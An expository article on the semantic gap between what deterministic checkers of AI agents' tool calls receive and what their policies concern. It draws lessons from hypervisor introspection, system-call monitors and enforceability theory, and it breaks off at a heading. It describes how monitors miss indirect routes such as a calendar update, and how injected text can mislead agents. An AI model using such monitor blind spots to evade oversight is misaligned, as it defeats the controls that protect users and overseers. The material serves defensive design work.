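# The semantic gap between rule-based action monitors and what an AI agent's action does

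## What does a rule-based monitor see when an AI agent acts?

In computer security, the semantic gap is the difference between what a monitor receives about an action and what the monitor's policy is about. Researchers introduced the term in 2001 for programs that monitored an operating system from a layer below it. The same gap arises with AI agents, which send email, edit files and issue refunds through software interfaces. A company may want its agent never to disclose a customer's personal data, but the program that enforces this rule typically receives a function name and a few arguments. Whether the call discloses personal data depends on what a file contains, who is on a mailing list and who employs them, and the call may include none of this information.

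### Agents, tool calls and checkers

Here, an AI agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out steps towards a goal someone has stated in ordinary language. The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with particular arguments. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as `get_weather` with the location "Paris". The application then runs the function's code and returns the output to the model, which answers or makes further calls. Because the application runs the code, a model that has produced a call to `send_email` has not yet sent anything, and ordinary software can still block it.

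A deterministic checker runs after the model proposes an action and before the application carries it out. It allows or blocks the action by fixed rules, so the same input always gets the same verdict. In *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, a deterministic monitor intercepts every proposed call and compares the tool and its arguments with the policy. For rules about running totals, the monitor also tracks how much earlier calls have used. Such checkers are also commercial products. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) that customers could put one between their agents and their tools.

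Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets users add checks at a similar point. A small program called a hook runs after the model writes a tool call's parameters and before Claude Code processes the call. The hook receives the tool's name and input, and can allow the call, deny it, ask the user, or defer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a hook script denies any shell command that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. When the agent proposes to delete `/tmp/build` with this command, the script finds the string, and Claude Code blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

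What a monitor can prevent depends on its timing as well as its rules. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes monitors that only receive a report of an operation from those that hold the operation until they return a decision. Only the second kind can prevent the operation's effect, meaning the change it makes to files, accounts, messages or other state, including what other people receive.

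A checker's view is the information it receives about an action. For AWS's product, AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the full view of a plain rule: the caller, the tool, the gateway through which the call passes, and the tool's input parameters. If a parameter is a file name, the rule can test the name but not the file's contents. The view is a design choice and can be expanded. AWS has since added a policy language called Dogwood, whose rules, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, can also refer to earlier actions in the same session and to scores from content filters.

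### What a reference monitor must do

The usual standard for such a checker comes from a report that James P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972). The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson and his panel worried about a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write and run programs on the machine. Their remedy was to check every reference that a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of the references that its user may make. Anderson drew the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and privileges such as READ or WRITE in the cells. He named the idea the reference monitor and the hardware and software that carry it out the "reference validation mechanism"; writers on agents now mostly use the first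 name for both. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

1. It must be tamper proof.
2. It must always run, with no reference escaping it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson applied the list to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system worked on the user's behalf, which broke the second requirement. If the operating system itself is counted as the mechanism, it broke the third requirement, because it and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

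The requirements apply to agents with little change. AWS runs its rules outside the agent's code, where the agent cannot rewrite them. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, meets the third requirement with a checking core whose functions have formal proofs. The second requirement is easy to break by accident. Anthropic warns that a hook runs only when the model calls a tool, and that a file the user mentions with an @ sign enters the prompt without a tool call. A hook that guards file reads therefore never runs for that file.

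A monitor can meet all three requirements without understanding the request. It can be impossible to alter, impossible to avoid and proved correct, and still compare the wrong thing with the policy. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson wrote that the mechanism is a device for containing programs while they run, not a model of secure computing, and that a separate model has to define what "secure" means for the system. Leaving understanding out of the requirements probably caused few problems in his setting. The rules covered who could read or write which classified file, and a program's request identified the file and the operation, so the policy and the request were about the same things.

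That match is much weaker for agents. *Agenra* gives an example of its own limits. A monitor may have a rule that mail can go only to the address a company directory lists for a person. If an attacker has corrupted the directory, the monitor follows its rule correctly and the mail goes to the wrong address. The monitor also can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote into the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, counts the policy as part of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. According to the paper, verifying that a policy captures what users and system owners intended is an open research problem.

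### One instruction at five levels

In a hypothetical case, an employee tells an AI office agent with access to a calendar, a file store and email: "Move Thursday's review to Friday and send everyone the new notes." Company policy forbids customers' personal data from leaving the company. The review's mailing list has twelve addresses, eleven belonging to employees and one to an outside consultant. The second page of the notes gives a customer's name and private telephone number.

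| Level | What happens | What it shows about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | "Move Thursday's review to Friday and send everyone the new notes" | The purpose, but not who "everyone" is or what the notes contain |
| Tool calls | `update_event(review, Friday 10:00, sendUpdates=all)`; `send_email(to=review-list, attach=notes.docx)` | The name of a list and the name of a file |
| Network requests and system events | A process opens and reads `notes.docx`, connects to the calendar and mail servers, and sends encrypted data | Which file and which servers, but neither the final recipients nor the meaning of the text |
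| Change of state | The review has a new time; the mail server holds a new message with an attachment | The stored text and the expanded list, for anyone who inspects them |
| Who receives what | Twelve people get the notes, and one of them works elsewhere | A customer's telephone number has left the company |

The policy is about the bottom row, but the checker usually works at the level of the second. If an administrator had removed the consultant from the list the day before, or if the author of the notes had left out the telephone number, the assistant would have made exactly the same two calls and the policy would have permitted both. The text of the calls therefore doesn't distinguish the harmless versions from the harmful one.

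The calendar call deserves as much suspicion as the email, although its name suggests only a change of time. Google's *Events* reference page explains that the `sendUpdates` setting controls whether all guests, only those who do not use Google Calendar, or no guests are notified of the change. If the agent had also pasted a summary of the notes into the event's description, the call to reschedule the meeting could have sent the customer's details to the consultant.

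The mistake in this story happens without an attacker. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar case, in which an agent helping an employee email contracts to a supplier mistakenly includes confidential files that the supplier has no right to see. An attacker who plants instructions in a document can make such a mistake far more likely, but the checker faces the same difficulty either way.

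Permission at one level also does not settle permission at the next. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review it and delivers it to a named recipient. Zhou and Zhang count four separate decisions: access to the records, delegation of the review, disclosure to any outside service that processes the data, and the final release. The office assistant may well have had permission to open `notes.docx`, but, as they point out, permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

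### The gap defined

An agent proposes an action *a* when the world is in state *s*, which includes files, mailing lists, accounts and whatever has happened earlier. The checker receives information *v(a,s)* about the action in that state. The policy's verdict, *P(a,s)*, is either "permitted" or "forbidden". The checker decides using only *v(a,s)*, even though the verdict depends on the whole of *a* and *s*.

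Now take two cases, *(a,s)* and *(a′,s′)*, that give the checker the same view although the policy permits one and forbids the other. The checker is deterministic, so it returns one verdict for both, and one of the two verdicts is wrong. It can therefore be right every time only if, for all cases that can arise,

*v(a,s) = v(a′,s′)* implies *P(a,s) = P(a′,s′)*.

Conversely, if all cases with the same view have the same verdict, then a table that lists each view with its verdict is, in principle, a perfect checker. Ferrando states the same condition for monitors of agents, using whole histories of events instead of single actions, and notes that the condition concerns information and doesn't show how to build the monitor. A sufficient view is therefore only the first requirement. A separate theory covers which policies a deterministic checker can enforce.

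The semantic gap is present wherever the condition fails. *AgentSight* (2025), a tool for observing agents from the operating system, uses the phrase differently, for the distance between an agent's intent and its low-level actions. Under the definition by *v* and *P*, the gap depends on both the view and the policy, so a view that is enough for one policy can be useless for another. For example, a checker that receives the arguments of a refund call, including the order number and the amount, can enforce "no single refund above 500 dollars" without error because the amount is in the view. But it cannot enforce "no more than 500 dollars back on any one order". A first refund of 300 dollars is allowed and a second one on the same order is forbidden, but the two calls can be identical. A checker that also keeps a record of all earlier refunds closes this gap.

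*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a three-step example with shell commands. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, overwrites the report with a confidential server inventory, and runs the upload command again. The first and third commands are the same string, but a correct monitor must allow the first and deny the third. Checking system calls does not help by itself, because both uploads produce the same ones (`openat`, `read`, `connect` and `sendto`). The uploads differ in state, specifically in where the report's contents came from at each step.

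A checker with a gap can block an action that the policy permits, which is a false block, or allow an action that the policy forbids, which is a miss. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call these errors over-blocking and under-blocking. Anthropic's example hook would produce a false block if the policy was to protect the user's work and `/tmp/build` held only temporary files that the user wanted to clear.

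Suppose that over some months the office assistant makes 100 calls of the form `send_email(to=review-list, attach=notes.docx)`. The checker can't distinguish between them. The policy permits 90 of them, because the notes contain nothing sensitive or every recipient is an employee, and forbids the other 10. A fixed rule can either allow all 100 calls, with 10 misses, or block all 100, with 90 false blocks. Allowing them makes fewer errors, but a company that considers one leak worse than nine false blocks should block them all, which leaves the assistant unable to send the notes.

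A more capable judge with the same information would do no better. If a language model or a coin flip allowed every call with the same probability *p*, the expected number of errors would be 10*p* + 90(1 − *p*), which is never below 10. An "ask" verdict can change the outcome because the person who answers can open the notes and look up the list, but this could mean up to 100 interruptions.

Giving the checker more facts can reduce one kind of error and leave the other unchanged. Suppose the checker also receives the list's current members and their employers, and 80 of the 100 emails go only to employees. The policy permits all 80, so the checker can now allow them. Of the other 20, which include an outside recipient, 10 are permitted and 10 are forbidden. If the checker blocks all 20, it makes 10 false blocks, down from 90, and no misses. If it allows them, it makes the same 10 misses as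 before. To separate the permitted emails from the forbidden ones among these 20, it needs the text of the notes and a way to decide whether a passage is a customer's personal data.

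## How did earlier computer security deal with this gap?

In the early 2000s, security researchers worked on monitors that could read every byte of a computer's memory and disk. This was all the data the monitors needed to enforce policies about files, users and running programs, but the bytes weren't labeled as belonging to any of these, so the monitors had no ready way to interpret them.

### Security services beneath the operating system

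In 2001 Peter Chen and Brian Noble, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, proposed running operating systems and applications inside virtual machines, which are software imitations of computers. Most writers now call the program that runs virtual machines a hypervisor, and the operating system inside a virtual machine the guest. Chen and Noble wanted to put security services in the hypervisor's layer, below the guest. An intruder who takes over the guest can switch off logging that runs inside it, but can't reach a service in the layer below unless the hypervisor has a flaw. Chen and Noble expected a hypervisor to have fewer flaws than an operating system because it is smaller and simpler.

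A security service that runs in the hypervisor works at a lower level than the guest operating system's own concepts, a drawback that Chen and Noble called the semantic gap. Their example was a service that checks the integrity of files. The guest organises its disk into named files with owners, but the hypervisor handles only requests to read and write numbered blocks. If a request overwrites block 81,204, the service can record the change exactly. But to determine whether the block belongs to the password file or to a holiday photograph, it must interpret tables stored elsewhere on the disk, in a format that the guest's designers chose.

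Some services don't need to interpret what happens inside a virtual machine. Chen and Noble proposed a log from which an administrator could replay everything a virtual machine had done. The hypervisor has to save a starting state, the inputs from outside and the exact moment at which each input or interruption took effect. These determine the rest of the run, so the hypervisor can record it without identifying any files. The semantic gap matters again when the administrator wants to find out from the recording which network connection caused the password file to change.

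Chen and Noble proposed rebuilding the missing concepts below the guest operating system, which is easier because many operating systems share network protocols and file system formats. They already suspected that this might become impossible if an intruder modified the operating system.

Two years later, Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, named the approach virtual machine introspection: inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyse the software running inside it. They hoped it would give an intrusion detector a good view of the monitored computer while keeping the detector hard to attack. Existing detectors on the computer itself had a good view but could be disabled by an intruder, while those on the network were harder to attack but could examine only traffic. According to Bauman, Ayoade and Lin (2015),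 in *A Survey on Hypervisor-Based Monitoring*, the prototype, Livewire, obtained information about the software inside the virtual machine by using a modified program for analysing crashes of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. The program could already list processes and open files from a copy of memory.

The security argument for moving the monitor rests largely on the hypervisor being smaller than the kernel. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, puts the Xen hypervisor at 0.50 million lines of code and the Linux kernel at 12.01 million. From January 2006 to early March 2014, public records listed 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux. Xen had roughly 48 per million lines and Linux 75, so most of the difference comes from the amount of code. These rates are rough because the vulnerability counts cover all versions released in those years,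 while the line counts cover only one version of each. At half a million lines, Xen is still larger than Anderson would have accepted for a reference monitor.

### Listing processes from raw memory

An administrator can list the processes, or running programs, on a Linux guest by logging in and using the command `ps`. Jain and colleagues use the same task to show what a hypervisor must do when it has access only to the contents of memory and the processor's registers. Each step depends on an assumption that can fail.

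1. The monitor needs the layout of a process record. Linux keeps a record called `task_struct` for each process, with more than 50 fields in version 3.10, many of them pointers, which are the memory addresses of other records. The monitor's author can take the layout from the kernel's source code. A new kernel version or a different compiler can move the fields, and the monitor then reads one field's bytes as if they were another's.
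2. The monitor has to convert addresses. The kernel's pointers use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical locations with the help of tables in memory. One register holds the location of those tables. A copy of memory without that register's value is not enough to reconstruct the translation reliably.
3. The monitor follows the list. It starts at a known record, `init_task`, reads the fields and goes on to the next record. This finds every process only if every process is on the list. Linux uses a separate structure to decide which process runs next, so a process can be missing from the list and still run.
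4. The monitor looks for missing processes. It can scan all of memory for bytes that resemble a process record, or check whether the address tables in use match the process that is supposedly running. If it reads memory while the kernel is halfway through an update, it can mistake a harmless inconsistency for a hidden process.
5. Someone has to interpret the list. Malicious code can run inside a legitimate program's process, so a complete and accurate list may contain only innocent names.

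The method still works against some real attacks. In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a new introspection system on a recent Linux kernel against Diamorphine, a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity from within the operating system). When Diamorphine hid a test process, the process disappeared from the output of `ps`, but the monitor still found it in the kernel's own list. On a clean guest, the two lists matched exactly. Qu and colleagues explain that Diamorphine filters only what programs such as `ps` receive and leaves the kernel's list intact, so the test supports the third step against this kind of concealment, but not against a rootkit that alters the list itself.

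### Where the monitor's knowledge comes from

The process record is only one of many structures that a monitor may need to interpret. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 data structure instances, of 231 types, in the core set that a typical running Linux kernel uses for scheduling, memory management, and input and output. Researchers have found several ways to give a monitor knowledge of these structures, and each relies on its source of information about the guest being correct.

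Early tools relied on signatures that experts wrote by hand. A signature describes a data structure's layout and the values that a genuine instance can contain, such as a pointer that is never empty. Of the 64 systems that Bauman and colleagues surveyed, published between 2003 and 2014, 33 depended on manual work to reconstruct the guest's data structures. This work is tedious, though not difficult, and has to be repeated because a new version of Linux appears every two or three months and may change a layout.

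Source analysis automates much of this work. A tool called KOP examines the kernel's source code to determine which type of structure each pointer can lead to. It then follows the pointers from the kernel's global variables through a copy of memory, labelling each structure it reaches. However, some of the kernel's rules are only implicit in the source. For example, when Linux is about to discard a directory entry, the entry may still point to memory that the kernel has already reused for something else. The kernel never follows that pointer again, but a tool that doesn't account for this rule will follow it and mislabel what it finds. MAS, a later tool, added checks for invalid pointers.

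Researchers can also run programs on a trusted copy of the guest, observe how its data structures behave and derive rules, or signatures, for recognising the same structures elsewhere. Some tools also write wrong values into a field to see whether the kernel crashes. If it does, the restriction on that field's values becomes part of the signature. An attacker who wants the machine to keep running can't violate that restriction, so the signature is hard to evade, but it may also match bytes that aren't the structure. This approach assumes that the monitored system will behave as the copy did.

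Placing code inside the guest is simpler, because files and processes already have names there. The hypervisor can protect this code's memory from tampering, but the code still depends on the guest's kernel to run it and to return correct information. Bauman and colleagues count 12 systems that rely on some help from the guest, and describe this approach as avoiding the semantic gap while possibly weakening security.

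A system called VMST uses the operating system's own code to interpret a monitored guest's memory. It runs a clean copy of the guest's operating system in a second virtual machine and redirects that copy's reads of kernel data to the guest's memory. An administrator can then run the ordinary `ps` on the second machine and see the guest's processes, without anyone having written a signature. But a running kernel also writes data, such as the time a file was last opened, and these writes can make the two machines' records diverge. The approach also can't handle policies that depend on data on the disk, and Jain and colleagues report overheads of 9.3 to 500 times for VMST.

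All of these methods assume that the guest's kernel code has not changed since the monitor was built. Most hypervisor-based systems therefore also prevent changes to that code, and some load only kernel modules (add-on components) that an administrator has approved. The monitor then relies on the administrator to recognise a malicious module.

Scanning a kernel's memory can take from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so most monitors scan at intervals. One system needed 50 milliseconds per scan and kept its overhead at 1% by scanning every five seconds. Such a monitor can miss a change that an attacker makes and reverses between scans, and it can detect damage only after it happens. The preventive systems surveyed by Jain and colleagues all intercept writes to protected memory as they happen, which slows the system too much unless those writes are rare.

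A snapshot also contains too little history for some policies. It may show a packet waiting to be sent, but at that point Linux keeps no record of which process the packet came from. A monitor of agents has the same problem with the two identical uploads that Sistla and colleagues describe.

### An engineering problem and a security problem

Jain and colleagues' main finding was that all existing solutions to the semantic gap assumed the guest was benign, even though the purpose of introspection is to watch a system that an intruder may control. Garfinkel and Rosenblum's earlier design had the same conflict. They assumed that the code in the guest might be "totally malicious" and treated all information from the guest as "tainted", yet some of their policies relied on the guest's own structures to interpret memory. They accepted that an attacker who altered those structures might evade such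 policies, but designed the detector so that misleading data could not compromise it in any other way.

Many of the defences allow for malicious software arriving later, and require only that the kernel was clean when the monitor was built and that its data structures keep their meaning. Such a monitor can catch an intruder who changes the kernel's data. It fails when the intruder changes how the kernel uses the data, for instance by swapping the roles of two fields, because the monitor still reads them the old way.

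Jain and colleagues argued that researchers had been using one term for two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that can interpret a guest, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the security problem of defending against a guest that actively misleads the monitor, which they considered open. A solution to the strong version could not assume that the guest behaves honestly while the monitor is learning, or rely on inferences from the guest's source code without checking them while the guest runs.

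They were probably a little too optimistic about the engineering problem. A year later, Bauman and colleagues still found that the manual approach, the most common one in their survey, scaled extremely badly to different operating systems. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) applies machine learning to the same task, first on memory from the remote login program OpenSSH and then on the memory of whole virtual machines. Engineers can build a working monitor for a known system, but keeping it accurate as systems change still takes effort.

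Some later work on the security problem has changed which parties the monitor must trust. RealmEye, the system that Qu and colleagues tested against Diamorphine, is for confidential virtual machines. Cloud customers use these when they don't want to trust the cloud company. The hardware prevents the hypervisor from reading the guest's memory, which also rules out introspection from the hypervisor. Qu and colleagues moved the monitor into the Realm Management Monitor, a separate component that these customers already have to trust.

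00SEVen, an earlier system for AMD processors, located the kernel's structures using an external file that listed their addresses. In RealmEye's setting, such a file would have to pass through the untrusted hypervisor, which could alter it. RealmEye instead starts from an address in a processor register and searches the kernel's memory for the system call table, which it recognises by a dense run of pointers to kernel code. This removes the need for the file, but the search still relies on facts about how developers build Linux.

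Jain and colleagues also suggested requiring the untrusted system to supply evidence that the monitor can check. They took the idea from InkTag, a system that lets a trusted application run on an untrusted operating system. When the application asks the operating system to map a file into its memory, it also reports the request to the hypervisor. The operating system must then state which request it is fulfilling when it changes the application's memory tables. The hypervisor checks that the change affects the right region and compares the file's contents with stored fingerprints. If the operating system makes a false statement, the check fails. The scheme works only if the application reports its requests honestly.

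### Lessons from checking system calls

Monitors can also work at a higher level by checking system calls, which are a program's named requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or make a network connection. This resembles checking an agent's tool calls, because the checker receives an operation's name and arguments and then allows or denies it. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the mistakes that he and other developers made over several versions of Janus, a tool that confined applications by checking their system calls.

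Several mistakes came from copying the operating system's state into the checker. Janus needed the protocol of each network connection, so it recorded the protocol when a program created the connection and looked it up later. Its developers had overlooked some of the ways a program could change what the record referred to, so the record could become wrong. They were experienced Unix programmers and others had reviewed the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The solution was to get the protocol from the kernel whenever Janus needed it.

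File names caused similar trouble. The name `../foo` refers to different files depending on the program's working directory, and the root directory can also differ between processes. Janus first worked out the full name with its own code, which got some cases wrong. The developers then had it call the kernel's function in the context of the monitored program, which gave the correct answer and shortened the part of Janus that applied the policy by several hundred lines.

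The checker that limits refunds to 500 dollars per order has the same weakness if it keeps its own record of earlier refunds. If an employee issues a refund through another program, the record will be out of date and the checker may allow too much. By Garfinkel's reasoning, the checker should get the total from the payment system at each call. Even then, another refund could go through between the check and the payment. Garfinkel warns more generally that any state the decision relies on may change before the operation takes place, so a designer has to identify that state and everything that can modify it.

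Another lesson is that a checker can miss indirect paths to a resource. Designers usually guard the obvious operations, such as opening and renaming files, but a program may also be able to affect a file through a side effect of another operation or with the help of another process. Garfinkel considered just knowing all the routes to a resource one of the main difficulties of such a complex interface. The office assistant's calendar tool is an indirect path of this kind, and a rule that covers only `send_email` would miss it.

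Denying an operation can do harm as well. Some programs start with wide privileges and then make a system call to give them up. Garfinkel found several common programs that never checked whether this call had succeeded. If a checker blocked the call, the program kept running with all its privileges, so the denial made the system less safe. He advised designers to allow such calls or else stop the program. Where possible, he preferred to give a program a private copy of anything sensitive it tried to change, since this protects the original without disrupting the program.

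### What carries over to agents

Garfinkel could recommend querying the kernel because the kernel determines which file a name refers to. Some facts about an agent's action also have an authoritative source. The mail server stores the member list for `review-list`, and the payment system records the refunds on an order. A checker that gets these facts from the system that acts on them avoids the errors that come from keeping its own copy, provided it can trust that system.

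Much of the remaining meaning comes from parties with less authority. A tool's developer writes its name and description, so a checker that relies on them trusts the developer to describe the tool correctly. The agent can give a reason for its call, but relying on that reason is like relying on reports from code inside the guest. If an attacker's text has misled the model, the reason may be as unreliable as the call, and the checker then faces the strong semantic gap. InkTag's solution doesn't transfer directly because it relies on a trusted application to report what it asked for, and the agent is untrusted.

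Kernel monitors also have an advantage that monitors of agents only partly share. An attacker who hides data in a kernel must keep the kernel working, which is why signatures based on crashes are hard to evade. Some parts of a tool call are similarly constrained. For example, the recipient's address in a `send_email` call must be correct or the message won't reach them. But the message still arrives if the agent describes the attachment as harmless when it contains a customer's telephone number. A checker therefore has better reason to rely on the arguments that determine what a tool does than on the text that explains why.

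The policy is also harder to define for an agent. Designers of kernel monitors could write rules about processes and files, whose structures are defined in the kernel's source code. *AgentSight* points out that in conventional software the developer's intent is also in the source code, whereas an agent receives its user's intent in ordinary language. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), two agents write "forecast: increasing" and "forecast: decreasing" to a shared memory. The entries contradict each other, but a database that checks only for conflicting writes to the same data may not detect this. The paper also notes that when developers state a skill's preconditions in natural language, they lose the automatic checks that precisely typed interfaces allow.

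*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes part of the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Each rule applies at a level where its terms are defined. An agent turns a general instruction directly into tool calls, with no intermediate level where "sensitive" or "harmful" has a fixed meaning. The set of possible actions is also open-ended, because an agent can combine tools as it works and visit arbitrary web addresses.

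An engineer who doesn't know what a field of `task_struct` means can find out by reading the kernel's source code, but no comparable text defines what a user means by "everyone" in "send everyone the new notes". The user may have meant the whole mailing list or only the colleagues on it, and may have forgotten that the list includes a consultant.

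## Which policies can a deterministic checker enforce?

The condition on *v* and *P* assumed that the policy has a verdict on each action when the agent proposes it. Some policies don't, because the verdict depends on what the agent does later or on what it would have done with different data. Others have a verdict that no program can compute in every case. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) distinguishes a mechanism that can't observe the relevant events from one that has the information but lacks the computing power to use it. The semantic gap is a problem of observation, while the other limits would apply even to a checker that could see exactly what each action does.

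### Policies about a single run

The basic limit comes from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which studies monitors that follow a program's steps as it runs and terminate it when the next step would break the policy. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system access controls. It excludes tools that read a program's text beforehand to work out everything it might do.

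An execution is the sequence of steps in one run of a system, and it may be endless. Because inputs vary, a system has a set of possible executions, *E*. Schneider defined a policy as any yes-or-no condition on this whole set. A monitor, however, receives only the execution in progress and can't compare it with the others that the system might have produced. It can therefore enforce a policy *P* only if there is a test *p* for single executions such that

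*P(E)* holds exactly when *p(e)* holds for every *e* in *E*.

A policy of this form amounts to a set of permitted executions, and a system complies if all its executions belong to that set.

Policies on information flow restrict what someone can infer from a system's behaviour, and they can't be expressed as a test on each execution separately. Suppose an agent schedules a meeting about a customer, on either Thursday or Friday, and invites an outside consultant. If the agent picks the day at random, the consultant can't infer from it whether the customer has missed a payment. If the agent instead always picks Friday when the customer has missed a payment and Thursday otherwise, a consultant who knows this can infer the debt from the day. But both of these executions can also occur when the day is random, so a test that passes every execution of the random agent must pass them too. A monitor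 that applies such a test to one execution at a time can't catch the leak, even if it has the full text of every invitation and the customer's payment record.

*p* must meet two more conditions. First, if it rejects a finite beginning of an execution, it must also reject every continuation of that beginning. The system may stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a forbidden beginning just because later steps might make the execution acceptable. Second, if *p* rejects an execution, even an endless one, it must already reject some finite beginning of it, because the monitor has to decide after finitely many steps.

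A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property, meaning that every violation can be recognised after finitely many steps and no later event can repair it. The term is technical, and a safety property need not protect anyone from harm. "No single refund above 500 dollars" is a safety property because a refund of 600 dollars violates it permanently, whereas "Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not, because an answer may still come however long the customer has waited.

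Schneider proved that monitors of this class can enforce only safety properties, and he used deadlines to show that they can't enforce all of them. "Every complaint gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, since an unanswered complaint violates it as soon as the time is up. The monitor can't prevent that violation by terminating the program, because the clock keeps running. It could enforce a deadline measured in program steps, because termination would stop the count.

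Schneider described monitors as automata, machines that move between states in response to a program's steps. His simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the "no file read" state, where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. That second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates a program that tries to send a message.

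The usual way around the problem with information flow is to enforce a stricter policy that is a safety property, as this rule does. A program that sends nothing after reading a file can't put the file's contents into a message. But the office assistant must read `notes.docx` before sending the notes, so the rule would block the task whatever the notes contained. Like Garfinkel, Schneider warned that such a rule must cover every way of sending a message, which for the assistant includes the calendar update.

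### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than terminate the program can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied monitors that can also suppress and insert actions, which they called edit automata. Such a monitor can report to the program that an action has succeeded while holding it back, then carry out the stored actions once the sequence as a whole has become acceptable.

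Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy that any program that acts must eventually perform an audit. This is not a safety property, because a later audit can make up for any number of unaudited actions. An edit automaton enforces the policy by storing the actions until the audit arrives and then releasing them together. If the audit never comes, none of the actions takes effect. Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for every computable policy in a class they called renewal properties, provided that the policy permits a program to do nothing. A renewal property permits an endless execution exactly when it permits infinitely many of that execution's beginnings. Every safety property is a renewal property.

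The technique only works for actions that can be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, check what the program does with the reply and then unsend the email. A monitor can hold an agent's file edits in a private copy, much as Garfinkel recommended for system calls. But if the agent needs the answer to an email, a web search or a payment request before it can continue, the monitor has to either allow the action or block it.

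Schneider's clock example shows a different kind of limit, which Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) built into the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. They divided events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed, so the policy is enforceable. Another policy requires a delivery within three time units of each request. This one is not enforceable, because the violation occurs when time passes the deadline, and the monitor can't prevent that. In general, a policy is enforceable only if the monitor can block the step that makes a violation final.

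Basin and colleagues mention administrative changes, such as giving a user a new role, as another kind of event that most monitors can only observe. The office assistant's checker probably can't stop an administrator from adding a consultant to `review-list`. If it learns of the change, it can still block the assistant from later sending customers' data to the list. But it couldn't enforce a policy that the list must never contain an outsider.

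### Ray's result for tool-using agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts this theory to agents. An agent's actions can include unlimited possible values, such as any recipient or amount, and many of their effects are irreversible. An agent also usually keeps running after a block and can propose another action.

In Ray's model, a checker called a gate decides on each action before it takes effect. The gate uses the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates that come from outside, such as "this recipient is on the approved list". Its memory consists of a finite set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and counters, which can be kept separately for each recipient or other key. The gate must be sound, meaning that no forbidden sequence of actions takes effect whatever the agent proposes, and transparent,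 meaning that it changes nothing if the agent's whole sequence of proposals is permitted.

Call a finite sequence of actions good if the agent can still continue it in a permitted way. Ray's theorem is that, for any policy that permits at least one execution, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when

1. the policy is a safety property, and
2. a machine with the gate's kind of memory, given the same predicates, can recognise the good sequences.

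One direction of the proof builds the gate, which runs the recognising machine alongside the agent and blocks any proposed action that would make the sequence so far no longer good. The gate is sound because only good sequences take effect and every violation of a safety property shows in a finite sequence. If all the agent's proposals comply, the machine never reaches a bad state and the gate never intervenes.

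For the other direction, suppose that a gate is sound and transparent but that the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless sequence *x₁, x₂, x₃, …* without a fatal step, meaning that each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some permitted sequence. When the agent proposes *x₁*, the gate has seen only the beginning of a permitted sequence, so a transparent gate must allow the action. The same is true of *x₂* and every later action. The gate therefore allows the entire forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness. (This step needs a stronger definition of soundness than Ray's, which counts only violations that show in a finite beginning, because this sequence has no such violation.) The gate also supplies the recognising machine, which runs the gate on a finite sequence and rejects the sequence at the first refusal. This machine accepts exactly the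 good sequences.

Ray's counterexample is the policy that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. If the gate blocks the first payment, it wrongly stops an agent that would have confirmed afterward. If it allows the payment, the money is gone even if the agent never confirms. Ray extends the argument to gates that decide at random. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but only if the payment can wait. A company can often change the policy to require confirmation before payment. This is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it by remembering which payments someone has confirmed.

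The theorem guarantees that a sound gate holds against every sequence of proposals, regardless of the agent's intentions or competence, even when an attacker has misled the agent. This guarantee depends on correct answers to the predicates. Ray's example is a rule against emailing personal data to recipients who aren't on an approved list. Looking up the list is simple, but only a fallible judge can assess whether a text contains personal data. Ray treats the errors of such judges separately, with statistics.

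### A daily spending cap

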